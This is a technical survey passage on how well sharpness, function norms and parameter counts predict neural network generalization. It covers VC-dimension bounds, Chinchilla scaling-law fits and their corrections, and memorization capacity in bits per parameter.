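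For each combination of architecture, dataset and optimizer, they trained about 50 networks and kept the 24 to 58 with a training loss of at most 0.01. The table shows how often sharpness to larger random changes and the function norm gave the wrong order, separately and together. The last column can be calculated from the others because, when the two measures disagree, exactly one is right.

| Network | Dataset | Sharpness alone | Function norm alone | Both | Share of pairs judged |
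|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% | 63% |
| VGG13 | CIFAR-10 | 21.2% | 24.1% | 2.8% | 58% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% | 86% |
| WideResNet without normalization | CIFAR-100 | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 66% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% | 76% |
| Vision transformer without normalization | CIFAR-100 | 32.0% | 17.2% | 12.8% | 68% |

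Cheng and colleagues conclude that the two factors together explain generalization well in most cases, with the clear exception of WideResNet without normalization. The size of the change to the weights mattered more than how they summarized the curvature. For a ResNet18 without normalization, with the parameter norm as the complexity measure, using large changes instead of infinitesimal ones cut the contradiction rate from 49.5% to 3.4%. When they pooled four architectures, the function norm had a contradiction rate of 2.1% with the same sharpness measure, compared with 28% to 37% for the other three norms.

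The error rates are low partly because the scoring skips every pair on which the measures disagree. Two measures that each order 80% of pairs correctly, with unrelated mistakes, would be wrong on only 6% of the pairs on which they agree. Unrelated mistakes would give an error rate of 5% for ResNet18 and 4.7% for the vision transformer. The observed rate for ResNet18 is 1.5%, which is lower than the scoring alone would explain, but the rate for the vision transformer is 9.4%.

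Curvature also made its worst predictions on transformers. The trace of the adjusted Hessian alone ranked 85% of pairs of vision transformers in the wrong order, so sharper solutions usually had smaller generalization gaps. Most of the predictive accuracy for these networks came from the function norm, and adding sharpness improved it only slightly. These networks are image classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

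The function norm has an advantage in this test because Cheng and colleagues measure the generalization gap in loss, whereas Jiang and colleagues used the error rate. Doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles its function norm and changes none of its predictions, but it raises the loss on a confident mistake from 5 nats to about 10. Networks with large scores can therefore have a large gap in loss without making more mistakes. Repeating the analysis with error rates would show how much of the function norm's success comes from this effect.

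### Correlation, valid bounds and causes

A measure can correlate with the generalization gap without giving a valid bound on it, and changing the measure's value need not change the gap. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector giving every training example a margin of at least 1. A theorem bounds its test error by an expression that grows with the length of that vector. Dividing the trained weights by 10 would shrink the expression without changing the test error. The expression might then no longer be a valid bound, because the margins could fall below the 1 that the theorem requires. The vector's length is useful in the bound because of how training produced it, but it does not cause the test error.

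Weight decay, which penalizes the squared weights, often improves test performance, yet the parameter norm scored only 0.05 in Jiang and colleagues' average over settings. Cheng and colleagues therefore distinguish a good penalty from a good explanation of generalization. A measure may also explain generalization even if penalizing it doesn't help. Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty may make training harder, or that SGD may already keep the measure low without it.

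Correlation is also weak evidence of causation, because one training setting can change both the measure and the generalization gap. Conditional mutual information removes some of this effect by holding settings fixed, but only two at a time. It can't hold all seven fixed, because there would be nothing left to compare.

### Why no bound is tight for all data

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove that no bound computed only from the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting, meaning close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They call a setting overparameterized when there are too few examples for any algorithm to learn reliably across all the distributions under consideration, so their definition doesn't involve counting parameters.

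For a bound that always holds and functions that fit the training data exactly, the main idea takes four steps:

1. Consider an algorithm that returns whichever exact fit has the lowest bound.

2. The true function also fits the data, so the bound for the chosen function is no higher than the bound for the true one.

3. No algorithm can learn reliably in this setting, so for some distributions the chosen function has a large test error, say 30%. Its bound must then be at least 30%, and so must the bound for the true function.

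4. Another algorithm might return the true function, which has no test error. The bound for it is still at least 30%, so it is not tight.

Gastpar and colleagues give a quantitative version of this result. For a class with VC dimension d and at most d/2 training examples, any estimate of test error is off by at least about 1/8 in some cases. An example with d equally likely inputs, half of them unseen, and labels set by coin tosses shows where the 1/8 might come from. A function that guesses the unseen labels is wrong on a quarter of all inputs on average, while the true function is never wrong. The training set and the function can be the same in both cases, so the estimate must be the same too. The best choice is 1/8, which is off by 1/8 either way. Gastpar and colleagues show that such failures affect at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

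Knowing the learning algorithm helps in bounding test error, but it isn't always enough. If an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same function, its training error is a good estimate of its test error, but it learns nothing. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, for rich enough classes of functions, an algorithm that learns certain parts of the class well cannot have a tight bound for every distribution. One such class is the parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, so choosing the wrong one gives a test error of 1/2 and choosing the right one gives 0. An estimate of 1/4 is off by 1/4 in both cases, which matches the limit in their theorem.

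The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds are still valid despite this result, because a bound can hold for all distributions and be tight for some of them. Test error can also still be estimated from held-out data, which adds information beyond the training set. To guarantee a tight bound without held-out data, Gastpar and colleagues recommend making assumptions about both the algorithm and the distribution, such as SGD on a particular kind of image data. They acknowledge that researchers may disagree about which published bounds already make these assumptions.

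## When is the raw parameter count still the right number?

The parameter count is a much better measure of how much a network could fit than of its generalization gap. It also helps predict how low a language model's loss will go when training data are plentiful. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, which concerned the generalization gap, the count ranked networks in the wrong order.

### The capacity of a ReLU network

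For ReLU networks of a given depth, capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of any such network with W weights and L layers satisfies

c × WL log(W/L) ≤ VC dimension ≤ C × WL log W

where c and C are constants. The two sides differ only inside the logarithm. With L fixed, going from one million weights to two million multiplies W log W by 2.1.

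The proof of the lower bound stores labels in the digits of the weights, much as the sine-wave classifier does:

1. Take 1,000 weights, each a binary fraction with 10 digits, and 10,000 inputs, one for each pair of a weight and a digit position.

2. The first layer picks out the weight that the input specifies. The later layers strip off its digits one at a time and output the digit in the specified position.

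3. Choosing the digits of the weights therefore produces any labelling of the 10,000 inputs.

This takes 53 layers and 1,322 parameters by the formulas in the proof, so the VC dimension is at least 7.6 times the parameter count. Depth adds capacity because the network needs more layers to read more digits. The weights also need enough digits to hold the labels, so the earlier limit of 32W for 32-bit weights applies at any depth.

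Two networks with the same W and L can differ in capacity. The upper bound holds for every architecture, but the lower bound only shows that some architecture comes close to it. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a sharper upper bound that replaces L with an average depth. To calculate the average depth, we count the weights up to and including each layer, add up these totals and divide by W. If a three-layer network has 900 of its 1,000 weights in the first layer and 50 in each of the others, its average depth is 2.85. If the 900 weights are in the last layer instead, it is 1.15. Weights near the input can therefore add more capacity than weights near the output.

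The VC dimension of a linear classifier equals its number of coefficients. If the five models in the noise-fitting example used their features to classify inputs, they would have VC dimensions of 50, 90, 110, 200 and 1,000.

### Why this says little about a large trained network

The classical guarantee limits the generalization gap to about √(VC dimension/n), so it is informative only when the number of training examples, n, is much larger than the VC dimension. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images. Even if we use the parameter count alone as the VC dimension, leaving out the factor L log W, the limit is about 5.7, while the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1.

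When the VC dimension exceeds n, the network could label some set of n inputs in every possible way, but we can't infer from this whether it learned a rule or memorized its training labels.

### Predicting loss from parameters and tokens

In language modelling, the parameter count has a different use. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, they fitted

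loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss of a perfectly trained transformer with only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make the model larger, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better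 on a wide range of tasks.

The constants they published were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from a figure and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had made the published formula worse still. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter as the best ratio, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected formula agrees with 20:

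loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For the two models, it gives these values in nats per token:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher loses less from limited size but more from limited data. Even here, then, N alone does not rank the two models correctly.

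### The formula in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since questioned both the formula's inputs and its shape. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 with every version. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes little except A, but adding the same number to every count bends the curve. In their tests, such additions moved α from 0.20 to 0.48.

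Differences in counting also help explain the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced it to the computation in the last layer, the length of the warmup at the start of training, and optimizer settings that should change with scale.

A more basic objection concerns the plus sign between the size and data terms. It implies that an extra billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model trains on a billion tokens or a trillion. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated this effect from hundreds of training runs and found that extra parameters generally help more when there are more data. They therefore raise the sum to a power:

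loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

For runs larger than any used in the fit, this cut the average prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own collection of models, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that general-purpose regression methods fit the Chinchilla data better than the original formula does.

The choice of training runs also affects the fit, because the effects of N and D are hard to separate if the two always rise together. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted value of A for models trained on Wikipedia was 4.26 million with a set of runs in which N and D always rose together, and 239 with a set that varied the ratio of D to N.

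N may also be a proxy for width and depth. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the loss from limited model size is the sum of two terms, one inversely proportional to the network's width and the other to its depth. The parameter count is roughly proportional to width² × depth, and at the best shape for a given N, the width term is twice the depth term. If we double the width and quarter the depth from there, N stays the same but the two terms change from 2 + 1 to 1 + 4, so the loss from limited size rises by two thirds. On this account, N predicts loss well because designers choose similar, near-optimal shapes. This is a position paper, and its evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker than its evidence for the effect of training time.

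*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers no longer treat the ratio as a rule, and often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run. LLaMA-3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

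### Why scaling laws do not rescue the count as a measure of overfitting

AIC and BIC add a penalty for each parameter, whereas in a scaling law each parameter lowers the predicted loss. The penalty and the scaling law are compatible because they concern different parts of the test error. AIC's penalty estimates the generalization gap, while the scaling law's A/N^α term is closer to the bias in the polynomial example, which fell as the degree rose.

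In large language model training, there is almost no gap between training loss and test loss. Most of the text is new to the model, so the loss on each batch, measured before the model learns from it, is already a test loss. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used the smoothed training loss to estimate test loss.

Having many examples per parameter also keeps overfitting small in ordinary regression. In the noise-fitting example with 50 features, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 reduces the gap from 1.52 to 0.10. But a high ratio isn't essential when the model sees each example only once, because it has little opportunity to memorize it. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Hoffmann and colleagues list, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, so it was overparameterized by a simple count.

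Classical capacity bounds don't explain the small gap either. Chinchilla has W = 70 billion parameters, and the natural logarithm of W is about 25, so W log W is larger than its number of training tokens before we multiply by depth. The useful bounds for language models depend instead on the number of bits needed to describe the model.

### How many bits a parameter can store

The strongest evidence for parameter count as a measure of capacity comes from experiments on memorization. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style transformers on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704. If we can encode a sequence in 204 bits using the trained model's probabilities, the model has memorized the other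 500.

The total memorized rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. The highest total, taken as the model's capacity, was close to proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits each. For instance, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. The measured capacity is a lower limit, since a model might store more with better training.

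Morris and colleagues then used real text and compared the information in the training set with the model's capacity. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the capacity and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. This is double descent with the size of the dataset on the horizontal axis. The peak comes where the number of bits in the data roughly equals 3.6 times the number of parameters, whereas in linear regression it comes where the number of labels equals the number of parameters. One theory they offer is that a model without room to memorize each example has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalize.

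Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured models' capacity to store facts rather than random strings. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these facts out in varied English sentences. They then calculated the minimum information a model must store to predict the names and facts as accurately as it did, ignoring the surrounding wording. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

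In a dataset of 10 million people, the facts about each person, including the name, amount to about 52 bits, or 516 million bits in all. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could learn a dataset almost perfectly if it had to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so about 290 million parameters would be enough.

The number of bits per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test with another family of transformers and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter, but capacity again rose almost linearly with size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship between capacity and size to estimate a model's undisclosed size from how many facts it can recall.

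We can use the higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, to check whether large language models could interpolate their training data. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, E is 1.82 nats, so each token contains about 2.6 bits that even an ideal model could not predict. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a model can store 0.18 bits per token, or 7% of what it would have to memorize. For LLaMA-3 8B, the share is below 0.1%. Gopher, with about one token per parameter, would have had enough capacity, but it did not see its training data the many times that memorization requires. These are rough estimates, because the largest models in the capacity experiment had only about 20 million parameters.

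### Which parameters to count

Many current models have two parameter counts. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports 816 billion total parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. A rule of 20 training tokens per parameter would call for 16 trillion tokens by the total count and 0.84 trillion by the active count.

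The compute needed to process a token follows the active parameter count, but the amount a model can store is closer to following the total. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models with 32 experts, which used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, stored only 1.3 times less than ordinary models with the same total. If that held for Muse Spark Open, it could store about 1.3 trillion bits of facts, compared with 84 billion for an ordinary model with 42 billion parameters. Loss may not follow either count, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their loss formula to models that use every parameter for every token.

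Numerical precision has little effect on capacity per parameter, down to a point. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li lost almost nothing by rounding trained models to 8 bits per parameter, but rounding to 4 bits cut the information stored from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Developers do use reduced precision in practice. At 16 bits per parameter, Muse Spark Open would take up 1.6 terabytes, but Meta runs it on two computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which leaves room for about 10 bits per parameter. A parameter count is therefore an incomplete measure of storage unless the precision is also given.

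Shared weights also make the parameter count ambiguous. Many language models use the same table to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores. In the smallest Chinchilla model, that table has 16.5 million entries. By the standard formula in Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, the model has 42 million parameters if we count the table once, 58 million if we count it twice and 25 million if we leave it out. In the largest model, the table is about 1% of the total. The choice therefore changes the counts of small models by a much larger percentage than those of large models, which distorts the fitted exponent.

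### Repeated data

A scaling law in N and D assumes that nearly every token is new. When developers run short of text and train on it several times, a larger model can memorize more of it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. *Scaling Collider Event Generation with Residual-Quantized Tokens* (2026), which applies the same idea to models of particle collisions, writes it as

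penalty = P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

where U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of extra passes through it, and the other symbols are fitted constants. With no repetition, R is zero and the penalty disappears. With repetition, it grows with N while A/N^α shrinks, so the predicted loss follows a U-shaped curve as the model gets larger. The parameter count then acts as a measure of overfitting again, as it did in classical statistics.

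Researchers still dispute how soon repetition becomes harmful. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps may limit large models more than the amount of unique text does. If so, reusing a dataset that is large and varied enough could keep lowering the loss. The penalty also keeps rising with N, with no second descent. Nakkiran and colleagues' image networks did show a second descent after thousands of passes through the same data, so a penalty of this form is unlikely to hold at every size.
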